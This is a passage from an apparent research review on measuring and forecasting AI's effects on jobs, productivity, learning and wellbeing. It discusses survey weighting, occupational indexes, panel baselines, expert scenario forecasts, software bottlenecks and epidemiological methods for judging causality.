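| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
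| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The measured rate of AI use depends on weighting because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. Suppose an economy has nine firms of ten people and one firm of 1,000, only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 92% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 46% of workers use it themselves.

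The second row of the table suggests that differences of this kind are not the main reason the surveys disagree, although Allen thinks they probably are. That row comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026), which found that weighting the official survey by employment raises its rate from 18% to 32%. This accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the first and last rows. Much of the rest probably reflects who answers and what they count as using AI. The last two rows are based on answers from senior executives, who Allen notes may feel pressure to report AI use. In the official survey, 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know.

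A yes-or-no question also treats light and heavy use alike. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. For attribution, measuring hours of use would be more useful than another estimate of how many people have tried it.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI adoption at 17 to 20% of firms between December 2025 and May 2026, and at 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. These figures can be compared with one another, but the series began in its present form three years after ChatGPT's release.

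### The Yale tracker

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for AI's effects in the mix of jobs people do. It uses the Current Population Survey to calculate a dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,\text{after}} - s_{i,\text{before}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the percentage of workers in occupation $i$. If three occupations start with 50, 30 and 20% of workers and end with 46, 31 and 23%, the index is

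$$\frac{|46-50| + |31-30| + |23-20|}{2} = \frac{4 + 1 + 3}{2} = 4 \text{ points}$$

4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The sum is halved because each move counts twice, once in the occupation the worker leaves and once in the one they enter.

The lab compares the change since ChatGPT's release with that after earlier technologies arrived. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, the index moved about 7 points in the six years after 1996, as the internet spread, and the change in the AI period was about one point larger in the lab's October 2025 edition. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, by co-authors of that edition, reports that the faster change began before ChatGPT. It also reports that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady, and that the share of unemployed people coming from such jobs had not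 been rising.

The lab reached much the same conclusion a year later. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

This is good evidence against a large, economy-wide upheaval. It says much less about young workers, because there are too few of them to move the index far. The changes in the payroll study cut the two most exposed fifths' share of 22- to 25-year-olds' jobs by about 5.3 percentage points. That age group held 7.4% of all jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample, so the effect on an index that compares just these two groups of occupations is

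$$0.074 \times 5.3 \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

Even this small shift could disappear if older workers moved the other way. The whole decline behind the argument about young workers is smaller than the one-point difference between the AI and internet periods. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the Yale researchers called the recent speed-up "not a large difference".

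Because the index uses occupations' shares of total jobs, it would also stay at zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs. It doesn't measure pay or changes in what people do within an occupation. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because an ageing population needs more nurses.

Random error pushes the index upwards. Suppose two surveys each sample $n$ workers from an unchanging labour market with $K$ equally common occupations. The measured shares will differ slightly by luck, and because the index ignores plus and minus signs, these errors add up instead of cancelling. On average the index will be about

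$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi n}}$$

With 400 occupations and 50,000 workers, the error is 0.05, or 5 points, even when nothing has changed. Pooling several months of data reduces the error, and comparing the AI period with earlier ones removes much of it if the lab measures all periods the same way. But a small difference between periods is still hard to interpret.

The lab's researchers accept that their method is coarse. They write that it might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house. Using it to detect large effects is reasonable, as long as nobody takes a finding of no effect as proof that there are no small or early ones.

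### Looking below the national average

Unemployment figures can also miss a slowdown in recruitment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing there. More detailed official data are beginning to show what national averages leave out.

In a Census Bureau working paper, Orr and colleagues found that among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which the unemployment figures used by Fairlie and Wu would not show. The fall in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026, though some graduates may have returned to study.

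California has built a tracker from unemployment insurance claims. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and they rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries.

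AI could explain this pattern, but so could a slump in the technology industry, which would hit the Bay Area hardest and mostly affect graduates in exposed jobs. To separate the two, researchers could check whether claims also rose among exposed workers outside technology and outside the Bay Area. The tracker doesn't cover graduates who never found a first job, since people generally need previous earnings to claim.

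The number of new claims from highly exposed occupations also depends on how exposure is measured. In September 2026 the three-month average was 49,900 by a measure that rates what AI could do, and 65,300 by one that reflects how people use it. Both averages had fallen since the previous month, but switching from the first measure to the second would show a rise of nearly a third.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 national indicators for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026 it classed seven as showing no evidence of such growth, three as showing mild evidence and two as showing strong evidence. One of those two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. But that share has been rising for a long time, so its continued rise is weak evidence about AI unless it speeds up.

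### Baselines for thinking and wellbeing

No monthly survey measures how well people think, but long-running studies already have measurements of several outcomes from before ChatGPT. Adding a few questions about AI would make these studies far more useful.

Household panels, which interview the same people repeatedly, are the best candidates for monitoring wellbeing. Understanding Society has run in the United Kingdom since 2009, and the German Socio-Economic Panel has run since 1984. Both have years of answers on mental health or life satisfaction.

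| Outcome | Measurements from before 2022 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distress and life satisfaction | Household panels such as the British and German ones | Too few people to study rare illnesses |
| Teenage depression | The US government's yearly survey | Different teenagers each year |
| Reading, maths and science | PISA | Different pupils each round |
| Children's cognitive development | The American ABCD study, which first tested nearly 12,000 children at age 9 or 10 | Participants were already teenagers when ChatGPT appeared |
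| Memory in later life | The US Health and Retirement Study, since 1992 | Mostly people over 50 |
| Professional skill without AI | Detection rates in colonoscopy | Almost every other occupation |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | None | Few people had a chatbot to depend on |

Panel measurements from before chatbots existed show who was already struggling. If heavy chatbot users in a panel are lonelier than other people by 0.30 standard deviations in 2026, but the same people were already lonelier by 0.25 in 2021, at most 0.05 standard deviations of the gap is new. The same kind of check showed that Danish chatbot users already earned more than non-users before chatbots existed.

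A panel can also detect small changes. With 20,000 people, a fifth of them heavy users, and a correlation of 0.6 between people's earlier and later answers, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between the change in heavy users' loneliness and the change in everyone else's. That is less than half the effect Zhao and colleagues found when they paid people to give up AI. A panel can't rule out that something else changed in heavy users' lives, such as a divorce, but panel surveys usually include questions about such events.

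The questions would need to cover what people use AI for, since the type of use made a difference in PISA. Researchers should also ask soon, because in five years people will struggle to remember when they started using AI. A wrong start date can put part of the effect into the baseline.

The most urgent gap is in data on young children. ABCD data can show how chatbots affect people who first used them as teenagers, but not people who had them while learning to read. The Australian regulator's sample starts at age ten. A new study of four-year-olds could still record a baseline before most of them type a question into a chatbot, although many will have parents who use one.

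The United Nations panel says that existing evidence on human flourishing and autonomy consists of "snapshots" and doesn't show the cumulative effect. Asking the same people the same questions for ten years is slow, but there is no obvious other way to measure that effect.

### Getting data from AI companies

In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel warned that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give those systems more access for measurement. It wants this done in a way that protects privacy and keeps costs down. The purposes it lists are all economic, including productivity, wages, trade and the distribution of gains. It does not list skills or mental health, which need better data just as much because the panel's complaint about snapshots applies to them too.

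Brookings likewise asks all the major AI companies to share usage data on individuals and businesses. The indexes these companies publish give only partial figures, and the United Nations panel notes that no provider publishes a total that can be compared across platforms.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments combine information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The combination is important because a list of incidents doesn't show how many people used the product. Fifty reports of a chatbot worsening someone's delusions would be alarming among 1,000 users but hard to interpret among 100 million.

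It would be easiest to start linking AI usage to payroll records with business customers. An AI company could give the national statistical office each business customer's tax number, the date it signed up and its number of active users each month. The office would match these to payroll records, remove the names and let approved researchers analyse the result on secure computers. None of this would require anyone to read users' conversations. The data would come close to the linked records that Meng and Chen want, and researchers would no longer have to guess at adoption from job adverts.

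The match would miss employees who use personal accounts at work. It also wouldn't remove selection, because firms choose when to adopt AI. But researchers could look for firms whose adoption date depended on something arbitrary, as Raymond and Dillon did with software contract reviews, and do so across the whole economy instead of for one product.

Linking individuals' chats to health records is much more sensitive and would normally require consent. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone having a psychotic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent. As a smaller step, researchers could ask existing panel members for permission to collect only the dates and lengths of their chatbot sessions. That would avoid errors in self-reported use without revealing what people said.

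The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest legal model. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A national regulator decides on each request, so a company can't refuse access just because a researcher has criticised it.

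The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to platform data, covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. The risks listed in the law don't include job losses or the decline of professional skills. Companies also don't always comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. An equivalent law for AI would need to name work and learning as legitimate research subjects, and set deadlines short enough that the model being studied is still in use when the data arrive.

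### The price of privacy

A 24-year-old actuary in a small town may be identifiable from age, job and place alone, so removing names isn't enough to protect people. Differential privacy gives stronger protection by adding random noise to every published count, which limits how confidently anyone can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A common version draws the noise from a distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

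With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. This hardly affects a count of 10,000 AI users in a city, but it makes a count of five people admitted to hospital after heavy chatbot use meaningless. Privacy protection therefore most reduces the accuracy of statistics on small groups and rare harms, which national averages already hide. For those questions, it is usually better to let a few researchers work on exact records in a secure facility and to check what they take out, although fewer people can then verify the work.

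### Who doesn't answer

Surveys have their own growing gap. The official US business survey received about 20,000 responses per round at the end of 2025, when each round went to roughly 200,000 firms, so about one in ten replied. If firms that use AI were one and a half times as likely to reply as others, a true adoption rate of 13% would appear as

$$\frac{0.13 \times 1.5}{0.13 \times 1.5 + 0.87} \approx 18\%$$

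The bureau can adjust for differences in size and industry between firms that reply and firms that don't, but not for differences in their enthusiasm about AI. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias, because the extra replies would share it.

The response rate for the Current Population Survey was around 90% in the early 2010s and has since fallen below 70%. A government shutdown also prevented interviewers from collecting any data for October 2025, which left a permanent gap in the data used by the Yale tracker and most other studies of AI and unemployment. Measuring AI's effects better depends partly on funding ordinary official statistics.

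Halving the random error takes four times as many people, so spending on larger samples has diminishing returns. Adding five questions to an existing panel, or linking records that companies and governments already hold, should usually give more information for the same money. These arrangements also need to last. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), from Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, recommends making continuous monitoring and evaluation a permanent part of AI policy.

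### Countries with the least data

Nearly all the sources above cover rich countries. The United Nations panel finds that evidence on AI's economic effects is concentrated on the United States and Europe, on uses in English, and on digital tasks that are easy to measure. It warns that policies based on this evidence may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

The direction of the error isn't obvious. According to research the panel cites, fewer jobs are exposed to AI in poorer countries, which suggests smaller effects. But in Latin America, exposure is concentrated among educated city-dwellers in formal jobs, so a small average effect could hide large losses in that group. A pupil whose school has few teachers may also gain more from an AI tutor, or lose more from a bad one, than a pupil in Turkey or Britain.

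The methods don't transfer easily between countries either. Payroll records and unemployment claims leave out people who work informally, and many countries lack a panel that could supply a baseline. AI companies' records span many countries, but they leave out the quarter of the world's population that is offline.

National statistics may also miss effects that cross borders. If an American publisher replaces a freelance translator in Nairobi with a chatbot, the translator isn't on the publisher's payroll, can't claim American unemployment insurance and won't appear in a count of American layoffs. Kenya's statistics may record lower earnings but not the reason. Adding a question about foreign clients and AI to labour-force surveys outside the rich world would at least show how common such cases are.

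## Forecasting the effects of AI systems that do not yet exist

Even perfect statistics would describe only the effects of AI systems that people have already used. A student choosing a degree in 2026 may still be working in the 2070s, and a government redesigning its schools has to plan decades ahead. Both need forecasts, but the evidence for them comes from systems that newer ones will soon replace.

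The relationship between AI and jobs changes while researchers are measuring it, which Lee calls non-stationarity. Early language models mainly affected work with text. Newer ones also handle images, audio and long series of steps, so they affect more occupations. A new way of using AI can also change its effects abruptly, even if the model's test scores stay nearly the same.

People also change their behaviour in response to forecasts. If forecasters predict that AI will halve the number of junior programming jobs by 2030, fewer students may choose computing. The expected unemployment among young programmers may then never appear, and the forecast will look wrong partly because people believed it. A forecast can also come true because firms stop recruiting juniors in anticipation, as some American firms may already have done. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique,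 after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can stop holding when a new policy changes people's expectations.

No statistical method fully avoids these problems, because every method learns from past data. Some researchers simulate the future instead. Lee describes a model of New York City in which 8.4 million simulated people, based on language models, decide whether to work. Researchers can put simulated people in conditions that have never existed, but the choices these simulated people make may reflect the quirks of the language model more than what real New Yorkers would do. Researchers can also ask experts what they expect under several assumptions about AI.

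### What economists expect by 2030

The largest exercise of this kind, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only 3% of invited experts finished it. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but they couldn't correct for any stronger interest in AI among those who took part.

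Participants estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, and forecast the US economy in each. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The last column of the table shows the economists' median forecast for annual growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

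| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 1.5% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| No scenario assumed | | | 1.2% |

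AI experts also forecast 1.2% with no scenario assumed, and 1.9% with rapid progress. Superforecasters forecast 1.0% and 2.0%.

The 1.2% forecast covers productivity growth from all causes, not just AI. Growth was 0.97% a year in the five years to 2025. The difference of about 0.2 points is a rough guide to what economists expect AI to add, but only if growth would otherwise have stayed the same.

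### Weighting the scenarios

A planner who doesn't know which scenario will happen can multiply each forecast by its probability and add the results:

$$0.386 \times 1.0 + 0.474 \times 1.5 + 0.140 \times 2.0 \approx 1.4\%$$

This is a little more than the 1.2% that economists forecast directly. The two figures can differ because the sum combines average probabilities with medians from different people. The same calculation for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) gives 2.5%, which matches the direct forecast.

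The planner can update the sum as AI develops. If the probability of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%, and the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, the productivity forecast would rise from 1.4% to 1.6%. So even major news about AI's abilities would change this forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

A weighted average can hide the outcomes that matter most, and a government that prepared only for the average would be unprepared for them. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% in early 2025. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance of 45.5% or less. That would mean tens of millions fewer people in the workforce.

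Conditional forecasts can also provide a rough counterfactual. Economists expect labour force participation of 59.2% in 2050 if progress by 2030 is slow, which is 4.2 percentage points higher than in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues convert this gap into about 10 million jobs lost to AI. The figure actually counts people outside the labour force, so it omits anyone who loses a job and keeps looking for another. The researchers warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. For example, it might have had cheaper energy or fewer trade wars, either of which could affect employment directly.

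### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
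| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

On these figures, two economists who agree completely about future AI may still disagree about its effect on growth, and each is very unsure of their own answer.

The 0.3% is probably too low, because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios and so counts disagreement about which of them is more likely as disagreement within a scenario. Economists disagree widely on this, with the middle half of them giving the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. But median growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so the error can't be very large. It moves roughly 1 to 2% of the total variation from the second row to the third, and most of the disagreement would still be about the economy.

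Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have imagined different things under the same label. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics than described. Progress could also go well beyond the rapid scenario, and the survey may have included few people who expect that.

If the finding holds, better predictions of AI's abilities won't settle the argument about its economic effects. Studies of how firms adopt AI and reorganise around it should help more.

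### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Economists in the survey think capable AI is likely, yet they forecast a fairly ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that many noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

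Another reason for such delays is the productivity J-curve, which the United Nations panel uses to explain weak productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output. It adopts AI, and ten of them spend a year reorganising records and retraining colleagues. AI makes the other 90 5% more productive, so the firm produces 90 × 1.05 = 94.5 units, and its measured productivity falls by 5.5%. The ten then return to their usual jobs. If the new methods make all 100 employees 20% more productive than they were before AI, output rises to 120 units.

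The early fall in measured productivity is partly an accounting problem. The ten employees created valuable routines and skills, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Later, these help the firm produce more but aren't counted as an input, so its productivity growth is overstated.

Small effects today are therefore compatible with both large effects later and AI never mattering much. The J-curve can explain flat productivity figures, but it is not evidence that productivity will rise. Firms that reorganised early could help distinguish the two possibilities, because their productivity should recover first. If it is still flat years after they finished reorganising, the J-curve becomes a less convincing explanation.

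Without assuming a particular scenario, most economists in the survey expect generative AI to assist with 40% of working hours by 2050, up from 10% in 2030. Yet they expect annual productivity growth to rise only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

### More code, but not much more software

Gains on single tasks may also produce little extra output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete tasks alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately.

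Autocomplete raised commits (saved batches of code changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. A forecast based on autocomplete alone would have been far too low within a few years.

The gains shrank as the work got closer to a finished product. Developers who used all three generations made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of different trends before adoption, but this doesn't rule out a change in workload at the time of adoption.

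They explain the pattern with bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to publish. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted work and the human effort at the next stage, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage of each and equal weights, output is

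$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the amount of human review, both starting at 1.

| Code | Review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

With 180% more code and no more review, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also doubled the amount of review, output would more than double. This is another way for small effects to become large, and it could happen much faster than growth along a J-curve. Extrapolating from today's 24% would not predict such an increase.

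More releases may not mean more value for users either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

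An economy-wide forecast has to allow for similar bottlenecks in every industry. Lee warns that adding up scores for single tasks can overestimate job losses in some occupations and miss how firms redesign others. Software development is also further ahead with AI than most other work, so neither the 180% nor the 30% figure is a reliable guide to law or nursing.

### Who has been right so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI itself would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most,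 predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The record for 2025 alone looks better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and nearly 13 points below the corrected result on a test of simple computer use. Forecasters who did well over one year could still be far off by the end of the next.

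Todd's result is a good reason to give the faster scenarios more weight than superforecasters did in the survey. It is a weaker reason to trust the people who did best, because all the predictions cover the same 18 months. Someone who always expects rapid progress would score well in a fast period and badly in a slow one.

Skill at predicting AI's abilities may not carry over to predicting its effects. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue, however, doesn't measure how AI affects customers' employees. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, while economists in the survey expect 6% in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly.

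AI may eventually make such forecasts cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known whether they can do the same for conditional questions, which the survey's scenarios depend on.

### Choosing indicators in advance

Forecasts are also useful for deciding what to monitor. If experts write down what they expect in each scenario, they cannot later claim to have predicted whatever happened. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and officials, recommends updating forecasts as field tests and usage data arrive. The table gives economists' median forecasts for four US indicators in 2030.

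| Indicator | Recent level | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Working hours assisted by AI should be the most useful early signal of which scenario is unfolding, because the forecast for rapid progress is three times the forecast for slow progress. Labour force participation is a poor way to tell the scenarios apart because the forecasts overlap. Economists' 80% range for 2030 is 57.3 to 65.0% with no scenario assumed and 54.7 to 62.3% with rapid progress, so a rate of 60% would fit either.

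It would be better to set a warning threshold for labour force participation relative to the forecast for slow AI progress than relative to today's level. If participation fell to 60.5% in 2030, it would be 2.1 points below its 2025 level, but economists expect a fall of 1.1 points even with slow progress, partly because the population is ageing. A threshold set two points below the 2025 level would count that expected fall as an effect of AI. A recession could still push participation below either threshold.

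Lee proposes scoring forecasts repeatedly, with rules that penalise overconfidence. The Brier score, for example, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Annual questions would show, well before 2050, which forecasters are reliable.

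### Forecasts of thinking and wellbeing

Most of this effort concerns the economy. Lee's proposed targets for prediction are all about work. The outcomes that Karger and colleagues summarise include only one measure of wellbeing, life satisfaction, and no measures of learning or skill.

Average life satisfaction is also too coarse a measure to show much. If AI companions made 5% of people one point less satisfied, the national average would fall by only 0.05, which would be lost when forecasters round to the nearest tenth. Superforecasters expect an average of 7.0 in 2050 in every scenario. They may be right, but their forecast doesn't help a government decide what to watch for.

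Forecasters could instead predict results from studies that already have a baseline. They could forecast 15-year-olds' reading scores in the next PISA round, loneliness in a national household panel, or how often doctors find adenomas on days without AI. The scenarios should describe how people use AI as well as what it can do, because a pupil's reading may depend more on whether the pupil asks a chatbot to write essays than on how well it can write them.

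Nobody yet knows who is good at forecasting these outcomes. A quick way to find out would be to have psychologists, teachers and superforecasters predict trial results before they are published. They could start with the Bradford social media trial, due in mid-2027, and new chatbot trials. Doing well would be some reason to take a person's forecasts for 2040 seriously.

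## Combining evidence from several disciplines

According to *The Singapore Consensus*, monitoring AI's effects on society will require "nuanced analysis, interdisciplinarity, and inclusion". This is hard in practice because each discipline measures something different, so an economist's payroll records and a psychologist's test scores may seem to conflict even when both are accurate.

Lee warns that a study combining two fields may impress researchers in one field while resting on naive assumptions about the other. For instance, a computer scientist might assume that pay measures skill, or an economist might assume that a model's test score shows what office workers can do with it. Lee recommends that people from both fields write and review such work.

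### Triangulation

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, often have to draw conclusions from imperfect studies. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. If such approaches give the same answer, bias is less likely to explain it. Agreement is most convincing when the likely biases would push the results in opposite directions.

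"Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology" sets five conditions for combining evidence from different approaches. Researchers must compare at least two approaches whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated, and all of them must address the same causal question. The comparison must allow for the length and timing of exposure. Researchers must also name each approach's main biases and, where possible, predict the direction in which each bias would shift the result.

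Drug trials, observational studies and genetic studies have all found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease, but the effect was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. The trials followed people for 4.6 years on average and the observational studies for 13.2 years. The genetic studies compared people whose genes had given them higher or lower blood pressure all their lives, about 55 years on average. The known biases would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and observational studies, so they can't explain this order. A better explanation is that the benefit grows with time. Similarly, a four-session trial of a chatbot and a ten-year panel study could both be right even if they found effects of very different sizes.

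Agreement means much less when studies share a source of error. Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical methods applied to one dataset as triangulation, because an unmeasured confounder can bias all their results. By that standard, the many adjustments in the payroll study of young American workers are useful checks but not independent evidence.

Studies with different data can share an error too. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how much research relies on the scores that Eloundou and colleagues first produced in 2023. The payroll study groups occupations by these scores, and the Danish study used them to choose which occupations to survey. When other researchers had three newer models apply the same scoring rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical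 work, so the choice of model could change how occupations rank, which matters more than the average.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches in advance so that they complement one another. Most evidence on AI has accumulated without such planning, as researchers used whatever data they could get.

### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

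Epidemiologists also have a well-known guide to judging whether an association is causal. In *The environment and disease* (1965), the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill offered nine considerations, which he did not intend as a checklist. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reviewed them in light of newer methods and found some much more useful than others. The last column of the table below applies Hill's considerations to AI.

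| Consideration | Question | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Limited, since even small average effects could matter |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study find it? | Good, if the studies cover similar AI systems |
| Specificity | Is the cause linked to one outcome in one group? | Poor |
| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | Essential, but first exposure is hard to date |
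| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more of the outcome? | Poor |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Limited, since people can find one for benefit or harm |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is already known? | Limited |
| Experiment | Does changing the cause change the outcome? | Good |
| Analogy | Have similar causes had similar effects? | Limited, since AI resembles both calculators and social media |

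Specificity is a poor test of AI's effects because a general-purpose technology should affect many outcomes. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest using negative controls instead. These are outcomes that the suspected cause could not plausibly affect, so an association with one of them is a sign of bias.

A dose-response pattern, in which outcomes worsen as use increases, is not a reliable test of whether chatbots cause harm. Struggling students may use chatbots more, which would link heavier use to worse outcomes even if chatbots did no harm. Chatbots could also cause harm without producing this pattern, since moderate use could help while heavy use harms. The PISA results, in which weekly users of AI outscored both occasional and daily users, are therefore weak evidence for or against harm.

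Even the date of first exposure can be unclear. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, while ambient exposure comes from institutions and other people who use it. A trainee who never uses AI still has ambient exposure if the supervisor now assigns first drafts to AI instead of to the trainee. The trainee may not know when this began, so a survey can't easily date it.

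*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves causal claims for randomised studies and treats usage logs and one-off surveys as evidence of correlation. This rule is sensible for a single study but too strict for the evidence as a whole. Doctors have excellent grounds for saying that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody was randomly assigned to smoke for thirty years.

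### Has AI weakened the skills of junior lawyers?

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI has weakened the skills of junior professionals. "Weakened" here includes skills they never acquired as well as skills they lost. The government could start by measuring how many planted flaws lawyers in their first five years of work find in a contract without using AI. The counterfactual is how many the same lawyers would have found if their firms had not adopted AI.

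| Discipline | What it would measure | Rival explanation it could test | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Grades of the juniors whom firms hire, and their later pay | Firms began hiring different people | Weak demand for lawyers lowers pay and can look like lost skill |
| Psychology | Flaws found without AI after a trial in which chance decides who trains with it | Weaker juniors choose to use AI more | A short trial misses losses that build up slowly |
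| Epidemiology | The same people's unaided scores from graduation to their fifth year | Juniors already differed before they started work | Juniors who begin to struggle turn to AI, which exaggerates its harm |
| Ethnography | Who drafts, checks and corrects each contract | Juniors lost practice because seniors were too busy or worked from home | A few firms may be unusual, and people may act differently when watched |

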